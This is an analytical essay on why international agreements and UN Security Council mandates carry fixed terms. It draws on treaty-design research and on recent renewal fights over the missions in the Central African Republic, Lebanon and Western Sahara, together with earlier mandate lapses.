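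Copelovitch and Putnam raised a different objection in *Design in Context* (2014). They argued that states rarely negotiate from scratch, that two states' existing agreements should influence the terms of the next one, and that earlier studies had left this out. They added information on existing agreements to Koremenos's 2005 data and reanalysed it. States that already had agreements with each other were more likely to include a time limit in a new one, and less likely to include an exit clause or outside settlement of disputes.

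Their finding complicates the insurance argument. Partners with a good record may accept an end date because they expect to renew, and so need few other protections. An end date could then reflect trust as well as worry about the future. A term length that works among old partners may therefore not suit states cooperating for the first time.

### Whether a fixed term weakens a commitment

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed term does not necessarily mean a weaker commitment. She was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had compared formal treaties, which need the Senate's consent, with executive agreements. Treaties stay in the US government's list of treaties in force longer, and he concluded that they signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos objected that he had counted an agreement as dead when it left the list, even if its members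 had always meant it to end. In her sample, the executive agreements that the United States had joined were much more likely than the treaties to involve high uncertainty and to have a fixed term.

Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set a quota for each exporting country to raise and steady the price of coffee. Importing countries policed the quotas, which also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. She thinks permanent quotas would have made the dispute intractable. With a limited term, each state had an interest in keeping to its quota until the end, because it could bargain for a better one afterwards. Members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962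 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one.

A permanent coffee quota would have given the African producers a growing reason to cheat or leave. On this argument, the fixed term made the commitment credible because states promised only what they would still want to do a few years later. The fixed term probably also helped bring in the United States. Washington disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War, and it was willing to depart from free trade temporarily.

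The coffee cartel's quotas lapsed in July 1989, when members could not agree on new terms, and coffee prices fell sharply. Koremenos is therefore too generous in saying that the cartel ended because it had solved its problems, like a treatment that stops once a broken limb has healed. The fixed terms kept the arrangement flexible for a quarter of a century, but they also created regular occasions for it to fail.

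Her broader point still holds. States may make a treaty permanent because it requires little of them. She thinks the coffee agreements, while they lasted, required more of governments than the permanent convention against racial discrimination does. Ranking them by duration alone would put the convention first.

### Why long terms make bargaining harder

In the 1980s, many scholars of international cooperation thought that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. They called this expectation the "shadow of the future". A state that might gain from cheating now holds back because its partners could retaliate later. For example, two rivals may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's.

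Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Almost any treaty could be written in many ways that all sides would prefer to no treaty, but the sides rank those versions differently. He modelled cooperation in two linked phases. In the first, two states bargain over which deal to adopt, and either can hold out in the hope that the other will give way. In the second, they carry out the deal and are repeatedly tempted to cheat. A long shadow of the future makes the second phase easier, but it makes bargaining harder because the terms will matter for longer and so are worth holding out for longer. Fearon thought this could explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the earlier theory did.

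A longer term can give states more reason to hold out for a larger share. Suppose an agreement produces 100 units a year for two states, which would naturally split them equally. One of them believes that holding out for six months will raise its share from 50 to 55. The delay costs it 25 units. If the agreement lasts two years, the larger share brings only 10 extra units, so holding out is a mistake. If it lasts ten years, the larger share brings 50, so holding out is worthwhile as long as the other side gives in. Both states may make the same calculation, in which case neither signs.

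Fixed terms should make agreements quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements from several fields. States took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as they did for those that had one or that members otherwise expected to be short.

Fixed-term agreements may be quicker to negotiate partly because of the subjects they cover. States may choose a short term because the matter is simple or urgent, and they would have settled it quickly anyway. Even if end dates do shorten negotiations, renewals can use up the time saved. If renegotiating takes as long as the first negotiation did, a fixed-term agreement has taken as much bargaining time as a permanent one by its first renewal. Members save time overall only if later rounds are quicker.

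Renewal also brings back some of the long-term stakes. If each new negotiation starts from the terms of the last, a state that wins a good share in the first round can expect to keep part of it in later rounds, so it will bargain over a two-year term as though it were longer.

### Why members invest less before a deadline

The economist Bård Harstad has studied the opposite problem, that members invest less when they expect to renegotiate. In *Climate Contracts* (2012), he modelled countries that emit greenhouse gases and can invest in cleaner technology. A treaty limits their emissions but cannot dictate their investments, which are hard for outsiders to verify.

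Suppose a country builds many wind farms under a fixed-term climate treaty and can then cut its emissions cheaply. When the treaty expires, the other countries know this and press it to accept a tighter limit than it would otherwise have faced, so they gain part of the benefit of its investment. A country that foresees this builds fewer wind farms. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It gets worse as the expiry date approaches, because most of the benefit of anything built then will come after the next negotiation.

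Harstad concluded that countries invest too little in technology if a treaty is short or close to its end. One remedy is to set stricter emission limits in short treaties and tighten them further towards the end, so that countries have to invest to comply. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016) he found that a short agreement can leave every country worse off than no agreement. This happens when technology is easy to copy. Countries already invest too little in technology that others can use for free, and the prospect of renegotiation discourages them further. In that case he recommends longer and stricter treaties.

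These are theoretical results about climate treaties, and they carry over to an international body only where members make investments that others can exploit later. For example, a state might dismantle a weapons plant because it trusts an inspectorate. When the inspectorate's mandate is about to end, the other members can demand concessions for renewing it, and the state no longer has the plant to fall back on. A state that expects this might delay dismantling the plant until after the renewal vote. It might also spend money on alternatives to the body to strengthen its bargaining position.

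### A two-year term against a ten-year term

A numerical example puts the costs side by side. It follows one body for ten years, and the numbers are invented:

- Each renegotiation costs members 10 units in staff time, delay and concessions.
- In any year there is a 10 per cent chance that the body's rules stop fitting the circumstances. They then cost members 20 units a year until the next renegotiation, which repairs them.
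- In the last two years of every term, members hold back investment, which costs them 4 units a year.

If working rules have a 10% chance of starting to fail each year, and failing rules are fixed only at renewal, the chance that the rules are failing in year t of a term is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. This is 0.10 in the first year and 0.19 in the second, so a two-year term has an average of 0.29 years of failing rules. Over ten years, five two-year terms average 1.45 such years, compared with 4.14 for a single ten-year term.

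| Term | Renegotiation | Stuck with bad rules | Lost investment | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 × 10 = 50 | 1.45 × 20 = 29 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 119 |
| Five years | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2.63 × 20 = 53 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 89 |
| Ten years | 1 × 10 = 10 | 4.14 × 20 = 83 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 101 |

The ten-year term produces a smaller total loss than the two-year term, although it leaves members with bad rules for almost three times as long. The difference comes from lost investment, without which the total would be 79 for the two-year term and 93 for the ten-year term. A two-year body is always within two years of its end date, so its members always have a deadline in view.

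If bad rules do about 27 units of damage a year, the two-year and ten-year terms have the same total, and above that the two-year term has the lower one. Doubling the cost of a renegotiation favors the ten-year term, raising its total to 111 and the two-year total to 169. Koremenos notes that renegotiating usually costs more when more states take part, so a body with 150 members has more reason to choose long terms than one with five. The five-year term has the lowest total of the three in all of these cases, though by only two units when renegotiation costs double.

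The example assumes that every renegotiation succeeds. But each extra renewal vote could end in deadlock, so members who value the body highly have a reason to choose a longer term than they would based on the table alone.

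## How a UN peacekeeping mandate is renewed

The UN Security Council gives most of its missions short terms, so it often has to bargain over renewing them. At the end of 2018 the UN had 14 peacekeeping operations, and the Council regularly renewed the mandates of 11, according to Security Council Report's *Is Christmas Really Over?* (2019). It also regularly renewed those of six political missions, which are mostly civilian. The other three peacekeeping operations, one in Kosovo and two observer missions dating from the 1940s, had open-ended mandates.

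Security Council members had the same argument at two successive renewals of the mission in the Central African Republic, known by its French acronym MINUSCA, and settled it differently each time. The Council sent peacekeepers there in 2014, a year after rebels overthrew the president and fighting between mostly Muslim and mostly Christian militias turned into massacres. The mandate now ends every 15 November unless the Council extends it.

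### Reports, reviews and the first draft

The Secretary-General sends Council members a report about 21 days before a peacekeeping mandate ends. The ten elected members need it most, since they have fewer diplomats and embassies than the permanent five. Until some time in the 1990s, the Council simply endorsed the report's proposals, but members now negotiate the mandate themselves. About 15 days before the end date, the head of the mission or another UN official presents the report. About 12 days before the end date, members meet the countries that supply the soldiers and police. Those countries take most of the physical risk, but critics say the meetings involve little real discussion and the advice given there does not make it into the mandate.

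The Secretary-General reports on MINUSCA every four months, and the October report matters most. Valentine Rugwabiza, who heads the mission, told the Central African prime minister in September 2026 that people generally await it eagerly because it describes the situation just before negotiations open (MINUSCA, 2026). She presented it in New York on 20 October. The Secretary-General had recommended extending the mandate for another year and keeping the mission's rapid-reaction forces intact, according to Africanews' *UN warns against premature exit of peacekeepers from Central African Republic* (2026).

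Sometimes the Council or the UN Secretariat also orders a strategic review, an independent assessment of whether a mission has the right tasks and resources. An outsider often leads it, and a "red team" of experts from outside the UN may challenge the reviewers' assumptions. When the Council asked for the review, the Secretary-General has tended to publish it. In most other cases he has given the Council only a summary and some of the recommendations.

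One Council member, called the penholder, then drafts the resolution. The penholder is almost always France, the United Kingdom or the United States. France is the penholder for the Central African Republic, its former colony, and the United States is the penholder for South Sudan. Penholders usually know the country better than other members, and they can pay for their own visits to the mission. Because they write the first draft, a member that dislikes something in it has to persuade the others to take it out.

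### The 2025 negotiations over MINUSCA

In October 2025 France sent a delegation to Bangui, the Central African capital, to consult the government. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra wrote to the Council, asking members to agree on the mission's troop ceiling, fund the mission adequately, and keep its civilian protection units and aircraft. Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2025) describes what followed almost day by day.

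On 29 October, France circulated a draft that extended the mandate by a year and kept the ceiling at 14,400 soldiers and 3,020 police, as the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States wanted a six-month term and a lower ceiling, but the other fourteen members opposed both. They argued that the UN's cash shortage was already constraining the mission, so a lower ceiling would change little in practice while sending the wrong signal to the government and the armed groups.

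After two rounds of talks, France put a revised text under silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China objected on 7 November, apparently at the request of the Central African government, which wanted the resolution to acknowledge its efforts to reserve 35 per cent of decision-making posts for women. The United States then sent comments. France revised the text and put it under silence again, but on 11 November the United States objected over the troop ceiling and Russia over a passage on disarming fighters. The next day France put the draft "in blue", the final form in which members vote on it, without trying silence a third time.

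The Council adopted the resolution by 14 votes to none on 13 November 2025, two days before the mandate would have ended. The United States abstained. Its representative said a six-month term would have let the Council use the country's elections to guide what the mission should do next (UN, 2025).

The concessions to the United States looked small. The Council lowered the ceiling to 14,046 soldiers and 2,999 police, the number already deployed. The United States had also asked for a new strategic review and a sunset clause to end the mission's electoral division after the elections. Other members replied that the mission had been reviewed in 2024 and now needed a concrete plan for handing over its work. The members agreed to ask the Secretary-General for a report on which tasks the mission could hand over and how soon it could close the electoral division. The United States wanted the report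 in June 2026 and others wanted it just before the November renewal, so they settled on 15 September.

### What changed in 2026

The report helped prepare for the next renewal. By late September, plans to hand some tasks to the state were taking shape, although the government in Bangui lacked the money and staff for them, according to Africa Intelligence's *UN report outlines scenario for withdrawal of MINUSCA* (2026). The elections had been held in December 2025 and April 2026. Touadéra was now calling for a phased withdrawal, according to Africanews' *UN weighs peacekeeping cuts in Central African Republic as mandate expires* (2026).

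On 12 November 2026, the Council unanimously extended the mandate to 15 November 2027. The United States praised the lower military ceiling and the removal of electoral tasks, according to allAfrica's *L'ONU renouvelle sa mission de paix pour un an* (2026).

| | Ceiling before November 2025 | Ceiling set in November 2025 | Ceiling set in November 2026 | In the country, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
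| Soldiers | 14,400 | 14,046 | 12,000 | about 10,000 |
| Police | 3,020 | 2,999 | 2,265 | about 2,000 |

The Council also cut the number of prison officers from 108 to 40, according to figures in Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). The Council set no date for the mission to leave. The handover of tasks is to be gradual and depend on conditions in the country.

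Different permanent members have had doubts about this mission at different times. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2605* records that China and Russia abstained on its renewal in 2021. They abstained again in 2022, along with Gabon (Africanews, 2022). By 2025 China and Russia were voting in favour, and the United States was abstaining instead. Any of the three could have ended the mission by vetoing a renewal, but they only abstained.

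### The separate decision on money

The Security Council sets a mission's mandate, but the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, sets its budget. An advisory committee first reviews the Secretary-General's budget proposals. The Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, then adopts the peacekeeping budgets each May or June, and they take effect on 1 July. Both committees examine missions post by post, which Security Council Report thinks can come close to a second review of the mandate. Because MINUSCA's mandate runs from November to November, each term draws on two budgets, and the Assembly has not yet adopted the second one when the Council votes.

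Member states then have to pay for the mission, but many pay late or only in part. Security Council Report's *UN Peace Operations at a Crossroads* (2026) attributes the arrears at the end of 2025 largely to the United States, whose share of the peacekeeping budget is roughly 27 per cent. The cash shortage forced missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home 25 per cent of their uniformed personnel. Early in 2026 the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse", and the UN expected to run out of cash in July if members did not pay.

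MINUSCA went from 14,046 soldiers in the country in November 2025 to about 10,000 a year later, a larger reduction than any the Council had voted for, while its ceiling stayed at 14,046. Between January and June 2026 the mission closed 21 bases and three field offices, which Rugwabiza described as a consolidation in areas that had become stable. The UN's *Security Gains in Central African Republic Must Translate to Political, Economic Success* (2026) reports that the mission's force commander had told the Council that lack of money was affecting operations on the ground.

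On 30 June armed groups attacked Am-Dafock, a town on the border with Sudan, and some 17,500 people fled, most of them to a small mission base nearby. The rains had cut off the roads. In her 20 October briefing to the Council, published by the mission as *Intervention de la Représentante spéciale Valentine Rugwabiza devant le Conseil de sécurité* (Rugwabiza, 2026), Rugwabiza said she had made the difficult decision to move soldiers and aircraft to Am-Dafock from other priority areas. She also said that, according to very preliminary findings, security had not significantly worsened where the mission had closed bases.

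The United States lost the argument over MINUSCA's troop numbers in November 2025, but within a year the mission had over a quarter fewer soldiers. The reduction was close to what the savings plan required, so unpaid contributions probably explain most of it. The lower troop ceiling of 2026 reflected a reduction that had already happened. A large contributor can therefore shrink a mission by not paying, without winning a vote, although the cut will be cruder because it falls on every mission at once, regardless of which ones members want to protect.

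### Terms of a year, six months or less

The Security Council renews most missions for a year at a time. For decades it renewed the force in Cyprus every six months. Before 2019 it also began renewing the missions in Western Sahara and Abyei for six months at a time, to push the parties back into negotiations. In 2010, it renewed its mission in Nepal, then in its last year, for four months at a time.

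A short mandate puts pressure on the parties only if they want the mission to stay, because a government that would be happy to see the peacekeepers leave loses nothing if the mandate ends. The Council seems to have changed its approach in Abyei, where it renewed the mandate for a full year in November 2025 and relied on benchmarks to apply pressure. In March 2026, Security Council Report considered the prospects of meeting those benchmarks bleak, with Sudan at war and South Sudan close to it.

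Members use a technical rollover when they still disagree about the mandate, or when they are waiting for peace talks or a strategic review to finish. This can leave the mission unable to plan, because its leaders have to recruit staff, sign contracts and ask governments for troops without knowing whether it will exist next season.

On 15 June 2026, two days before the Afghanistan mission's three-month extension ran out, the Security Council unanimously renewed its mandate until 17 June 2027. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of Afghanistan mission* (2026), the Council also asked for a strategic review by 31 March 2027, which should identify duplicated work and anything that prevents the mission from carrying out its tasks. The review is due eleven weeks before the mandate ends, which gives the Council enough time to use the findings if the permanent members can agree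 on how to interpret them.

### How much a renewal can change

The Council made its most drastic recent change in Lebanon, where UN troops have served in the south since 1978. In August 2025 the United States indicated that it would veto a renewal without a clear closing date. It particularly criticized the force for not confronting Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement. Security Council Report found no sign that any other member wanted to close the force. The others apparently preferred to base the timing of its withdrawal on conditions on the ground. But a veto would have ended the mandate within days, so they accepted a closing date and got a final term of 16 months in return, to 31 December 2026.

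The Council asked the Secretary-General to suggest by 1 June 2026 how, after the troops left, it could continue implementing Resolution 1701, which had ended the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. The deadline gave members time to plan a replacement, but they were still considering the options in August, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2026* (2026).

The Council removed tasks when it renewed its mission in Colombia, which verifies the 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC guerrillas. The mission began in 2017 by monitoring former fighters' return to civilian life and checking on security guarantees. The Council later added the agreement's chapters on rural reform and ethnic communities. On 30 October 2026 it extended the mission for a year but removed both additions, as Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission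 in Colombia* (2026) reported. The mission will no longer monitor these parts of the agreement, which rural and ethnic communities may care about more than the former fighters do.

In South Sudan, a threat had less effect. Early in 2026 the government reportedly ordered the UN mission to evacuate its staff from three counties where it planned to attack opposition forces. In February the United States told the Council that any further refusal by the government to cooperate would threaten the mission's viability. The Council nevertheless extended the mandate to 30 April 2027. The threat was hard to carry out because closing the mission would have removed UN staff from the whole country, and the government already wanted them out of three counties.

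In 2025 the Council renewed the mandates of eight peacekeeping missions and five political missions. According to Security Council Report, half of the peacekeeping renewals and one of the political renewals were not unanimous, whereas in 2019 the same organisation had written that most renewals were unanimous.

There is no equivalent count for renewals alone in 2026, but unanimity has also declined across all Council resolutions. The Council adopted 84 per cent of its resolutions unanimously from 2014 to 2023, 65 per cent in 2024, 61 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent (8 of 14) in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure covers few resolutions, and more mission mandates come up for renewal in the second half of the year. The unanimous vote on MINUSCA in November also shows that members can return to agreement when the text is revised to address the objecting member's concerns.

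### Who answers to whom

Supporters of regular renewal say that it keeps missions answerable to the Council. By Grant and Keohane's test of accountability, a renewal vote lets the Council penalise a mission but is a weak way to set standards or judge whether the mission has met them.

There are often too many standards for them to be useful. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the mission in South Sudan had 209 mandated tasks and could not possibly carry them all out. Diplomats call such texts "Christmas-tree mandates" because each member adds its own concerns and nobody removes the old ones. A mission with so many tasks will do well at some and badly at others, so a member can find evidence for whatever it already wanted to do. The Council has begun to rank tasks by priority, and the cut in Colombia went further and removed some.

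The Council gets most of its information from the Secretary-General, whose reports are detailed but come from the staff who run the missions it is supposed to be judging. In 2000 a panel chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi warned that if UN officials recommend only the troop numbers they think members will accept, the Council never learns what the job would take. Strategic reviews are meant to be more independent. According to Security Council Report, some have informed the Council's decisions, but in other cases members went ahead for political reasons.

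The Security Council does cut peacekeeping missions, but not always for bad performance. Several members called MINUSCA a success in October 2025, and a year later the Council cut it. The United States thinks missions should "work themselves out of a job", so a mission can be cut because it has done well. In Lebanon, the United States wanted the force closed because it thought the force had failed. Mission leaders who see both outcomes have less reason to believe that better results will protect their mandate.

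Host governments have no vote, but they can influence the text a good deal. French officials visited the Central African government before the text was drafted, and China raised an objection on its behalf during the negotiations. A host can also ask a mission to leave, and missions have left Mali, Sudan and Iraq in recent years after their governments did so. The Council tries to use renewal to hold host governments to their promises, as it did in Abyei and South Sudan. This gives it some power over governments that depend on the mission but very little over others.

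The people whom peacekeepers protect have the weakest position in the renewal process. The families who fled Am-Dafock had more at stake in MINUSCA's troop ceiling than anyone in New York, but the procedure gives them no part in setting it. Aid and human rights groups may lobby for them, and elected Council members sometimes take up their case. In November 2026, Liberia's representative, speaking for the Council's three African members, said that the institutions taking over MINUSCA's tasks must have the means to perform them, according to Africanews' *UN security council extends Central African Republic peacekeeping mission until 2027* (2026). But if the Central African state cannot perform those tasks, the Council members who approved the transfer and the governments that did not pay will face no penalty in a renewal vote.

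### Sixty years in Cyprus

The force in Cyprus is the usual example of a mandate renewed out of habit. The Council created it in March 1964 for three months, to stop fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Since 1974 it has patrolled a buffer zone that divides the island. The Council has extended it well over a hundred times, mostly for six months at a time, and there is still no political settlement.

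An end date can press the two sides to settle only if they believe the Council might let the mandate end. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from the past record alone, puts the chance of a first failure after n successes at 1/(n + 2), or about 1 per cent after a hundred renewals. The two sides also know how the permanent members intend to vote, so their estimate is probably lower. Six-month terms let the Council make the threat twice as often as yearly terms would have, but did not make it more believable.

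The long record of renewals does not prove that the force is useless. The votes would look the same whether members judged each time that fighting could restart if the troops left or extended the mandate without much thought. Cyprus has at least had a strategic review that the Council could read in full.

The clearest difference between Cyprus and the missions that changed most in 2025 and 2026 is the position of the permanent members. The United States was willing to let the force in Lebanon end, and its pressure also led the Council to close a small mission in the Yemeni port of Hodeidah in March 2026. The abstentions in the January 2026 vote on Cyprus came from Pakistan and Somalia, elected members without a veto.

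## When renewal fails

On 30 October 2026 the Security Council voted on two proposals to keep its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara and adopted neither. The mandate expired at midnight the next day. The mission, known by its French acronym MINURSO, had been there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, an Algerian-backed movement that wants independence. It was also supposed to prepare a referendum on the territory's future, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who could vote.

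### Two drafts and no mandate

The United States wrote one of the drafts. According to *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain*, by the advocacy group Western Sahara Resource Watch, it would have extended the mission to 31 October 2027 but removed the word "Referendum" from its name. It would also have made Morocco's 2007 plan, which offers the territory autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, the only basis for further negotiations. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported instead that the draft would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, later told the General Assembly that his text would have extended the mandate by a year and had changed many times during the talks, according to Le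 Reporter's *De nombreux pays expriment, devant l’AG de l’ONU, leur regret* (2026), so Lederer may have been describing an earlier version. On either account, the mission would have continued past October.

Russia's draft was a plain one-year extension that left the name and structure alone and did not mention the Moroccan plan.

The American draft won 11 votes, with three abstentions, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft then won three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The United States cast the vote against. Western Sahara Resource Watch calls this a veto, but the draft would have failed anyway because it was six votes short of the nine it needed.

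A mission can end this way because the Council votes on particular texts, each combining an extension with a view of what the mission is for, and never simply on whether the mission should continue. Both governments knew on 30 October that the mandate had a day left, yet Russia voted against the American text and the United States against the Russian one. Each therefore preferred a lapse, or at least the risk of one, to an extension on the other's terms. When two permanent members have such preferences, neither text can pass, however many members want the mission to stay. The mission could have continued only under a third text that both preferred to a lapse.

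The obvious option was a technical rollover of a few weeks. Western Sahara Resource Watch mentioned a shorter extension as a possible way out, but the Council did not adopt one. The vote came one day before the deadline, which left almost no time to negotiate one.

The 11 abstentions also spared the United States a choice. If six of the abstaining members had voted for the Russian draft, it would have had the nine votes it needed, and the United States would have had to either accept a plain extension or veto it alone.

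Support for renewal had been weakening for years. According to Security Council Report (2025), the Council had not renewed the mission unanimously since 2017. Russia began abstaining in 2018. The United Nations reported that the mandate passed in October 2025 with 11 votes, while China, Pakistan and Russia abstained and Algeria, then an elected member, did not take part. That resolution took the Moroccan plan as a basis for negotiations. A year later the United States tried to make the plan the only basis, and Russia cast a veto instead of abstaining. Renewal had become much less likely by then, so the mission's long record of successful votes was a poor guide to its prospects.

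### What followed in November

The United Nations began liquidating MINURSO, its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, on 1 November. When the mandate ended, the mission had nine team sites in the desert, four on the Moroccan side of the sand wall that divides the territory and five on the other, according to the UN's news service in Pan-African News Wire's *UN ‘Stands Ready’ to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts as MINURSO Mission Ends* (2026). A small team will dispose of the equipment. Associated Press' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* reported that about 160 military observers and 180 civilians were leaving and about 13 facilities would close. The Council had authorised 534 personnel, so the mission was already well below its permitted size.

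The European Union's ambassador complained to the General Assembly about a hasty withdrawal without an adequate transition. The force in Lebanon, by contrast, got 16 months' notice and a further year to leave.

According to allAfrica, Morocco's royal cabinet welcomed the lapse as a significant step toward closing the Sahara question at the United Nations, and argued that the Council should now stop its regular meetings on the territory and the Secretary-General should stop reporting on it. The UN disagrees. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the mission's departure did not cancel the right of the territory's people to self-determination, and that his envoy, Staffan de Mistura, would continue to seek a settlement.

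On 4 November the palace promised to keep respecting the ceasefire, which it presented as a voluntary commitment that had never depended on the mission, according to Africanews' *Sahara Occidental : le Maroc promet de respecter le cessez-le-feu sans la MINURSO* (2026). The foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, said Morocco's next aim was to remove the territory from the UN's list of places awaiting decolonisation.

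Algeria expressed deep regret. Reports of the Polisario Front's reaction seem to conflict. One of its diplomats called the vote a major Sahrawi victory, while the movement also told reporters that it was concerned about the mission's end. Both reactions make sense, because the vote defeated a text the Polisario feared but also ended the observer mission. In a letter to the Council on 22 October, its UN representative had warned that if the American draft passed, the Polisario would "have no choice but to disengage from the peace process as a whole" (Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

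The fighting had resumed long before the mandate ended. The Polisario gave up the ceasefire in November 2020, after a Moroccan operation in the buffer zone, and the UN has since described the hostilities as low-intensity. *Without UN Observers, Western Sahara Risks Military Escalation* (allAfrica, 2026), by Institute for Security Studies researcher Hassane Koné, lists three armed incidents that year. Polisario rockets injured two civilians in May, and in June a drone strike attributed to Morocco killed a Polisario commander. On 10 November, after the mandate had lapsed, a Moroccan drone reportedly hit a Mauritanian vehicle and killed one of the two people in it. The Polisario's leader, Brahim Ghali, declared a general mobilisation the same day, and Mauritania reinforced its border.

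Two of the three incidents happened while the observers were still on patrol, and a single incident in the first weeks after the lapse is too little to show that it made the territory more violent. The loss of information is easier to establish. No international observers remain to determine who fired on whom, and Oxfam said in The New Arab's *UN accused of 'abandoning responsibility' after pulling out of Western Sahara* that aid groups had lost their monitoring mechanism. Sahrawi activists fear more abuses for the same reason. The Council never asked the mission to monitor human rights, so the activists have mainly lost the presence of outsiders.

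Since 2022 the General Assembly has met automatically after every veto (United Nations, *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*). It did so on 10 and 11 November. Russia's representative said that the American text had marginalised the Polisario and that Russia had offered the plain extension to save the mission (Europa Press, *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara*, 2026). Waltz replied that a referendum could not be held on the ground (Infobae, *EEUU y Marruecos defienden su postura "práctica" sobre el Sáhara*, 2026). Latvia said that its vote for the American draft did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty, and the first day's debate produced no new decision on the territory's status (García, *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, 2026).

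Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve monitoring and similar functions. In an account published in early December, Koné mentions no new Council decision and still urges the UN and the African Union to prevent an escalation.

### Earlier lapses

Western Sahara is one of the few cases in which renewal has failed. For each mandate, the table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order, on the last text that would have extended it and came closest to passing. The entries are bodies ranging from armed peacekeeping forces to small teams of investigators, except for one, which is the permission to deliver aid to Syria.

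| Body or power | Ended | Vote to extend | Who ended it | Had it reported on that actor or an ally? | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive force in Macedonia | February 1999 | 13–1–1 | China | No | NATO troops and European monitors already there |
| Observers in Georgia | June 2009 | 10–1–4 | Russia | Yes, on Russia | EU monitors, without access to Abkhazia |
| Chemical-weapons investigators in Syria | November 2017 | 12–2–1 | Russia | Yes, on Syria | A team at the chemical-weapons inspectorate |
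| Anti-corruption commission in Guatemala | September 2019 | None | Guatemala's president | Yes, on him | A commission under the next president |
| Human Rights Council experts on Yemen | October 2021 | 18–21–7 | A majority of voting members | Yes, on a coalition that included one of them | Nothing comparable |
| Cross-border aid to Syria | July 2023 | 13–1–1 | Russia | No | Permission from the Syrian government |
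| Sanctions experts on Mali | August 2023 | 13–1–1 | Russia | Yes, on Mali and its Russian partners | Nothing |
| Sanctions experts on North Korea | April 2024 | 13–1–1 | Russia | Yes, on arms sent to Russia | A team run by eleven governments |
| Observers in Western Sahara | October 2026 | 11–1–3 | Russia and the United States, by deadlock | Yes, on Morocco, an American partner | Nothing so far |

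The UN force in Macedonia was the organization's first attempt to station peacekeepers in a country before a war. On 25 February 1999 China vetoed a six-month extension, saying that the country was stable and that the UN should spend its scarce money elsewhere. Few diplomats believed this explanation, because Macedonia had established diplomatic relations with Taiwan a month before. China had also vetoed military observers for Guatemala over Taiwan in 1997, though it relented within days. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than four weeks after the Macedonia veto, and more than 300,000 refugees crossed from Kosovo into Macedonia that spring.

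UN observers in Georgia monitored the line between government territory and Abkhazia, a breakaway region that Russia recognised as a state after its war with Georgia in August 2008. Western members proposed extending the mandate by only two weeks so that talks could continue. Russia vetoed the proposal on 15 June 2009 because the text referred to a resolution that affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity. As in Western Sahara, the dispute was over what the text implied about sovereignty. The mission had also embarrassed Russia a year earlier by concluding that a Russian military aircraft had shot down a Georgian drone.

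### Investigators and the states they investigate

The chemical-weapons investigators in Syria worked jointly for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that polices the global ban. The Council created the team unanimously in August 2015 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. In 2016 the investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks. Russia, Syria's main ally, still voted to renew the team's mandate that November.

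A year later Russia reversed its position and vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators reported that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November it vetoed an American draft, and a rival Bolivian draft that Russia backed won only four votes. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to keep the team working during further talks. Russia vetoed that too, and the mandate ended.

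Russia said the investigators had done poor work, and one of its complaints had some merit, since they had not visited Khan Shaykhun itself. But Russia had not tried to block them in 2016, when their findings were less damaging, and the text it favoured in 2017 would have required them to reconsider their conclusions.

A panel of experts monitored the Security Council's sanctions in Mali. In August 2023 it reported on violence by Malian troops and their foreign security partners, a phrase readers took to mean the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Mali's military government asked the Council to drop the sanctions. Russia proposed keeping them for one final year without the panel, but no other member voted for this. Both the sanctions and the panel then ended.

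The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so the United States can keep them in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them. But the experts who reported on breaches of those sanctions needed a new mandate every year, and the Council renewed it for 14 years. By early 2024 they were examining reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia asked the Council to make the sanctions subject to yearly renewal too, and when other members refused, it vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate on 28 March. The sanctions remain in force, but the Council no longer has anyone to investigate breaches.

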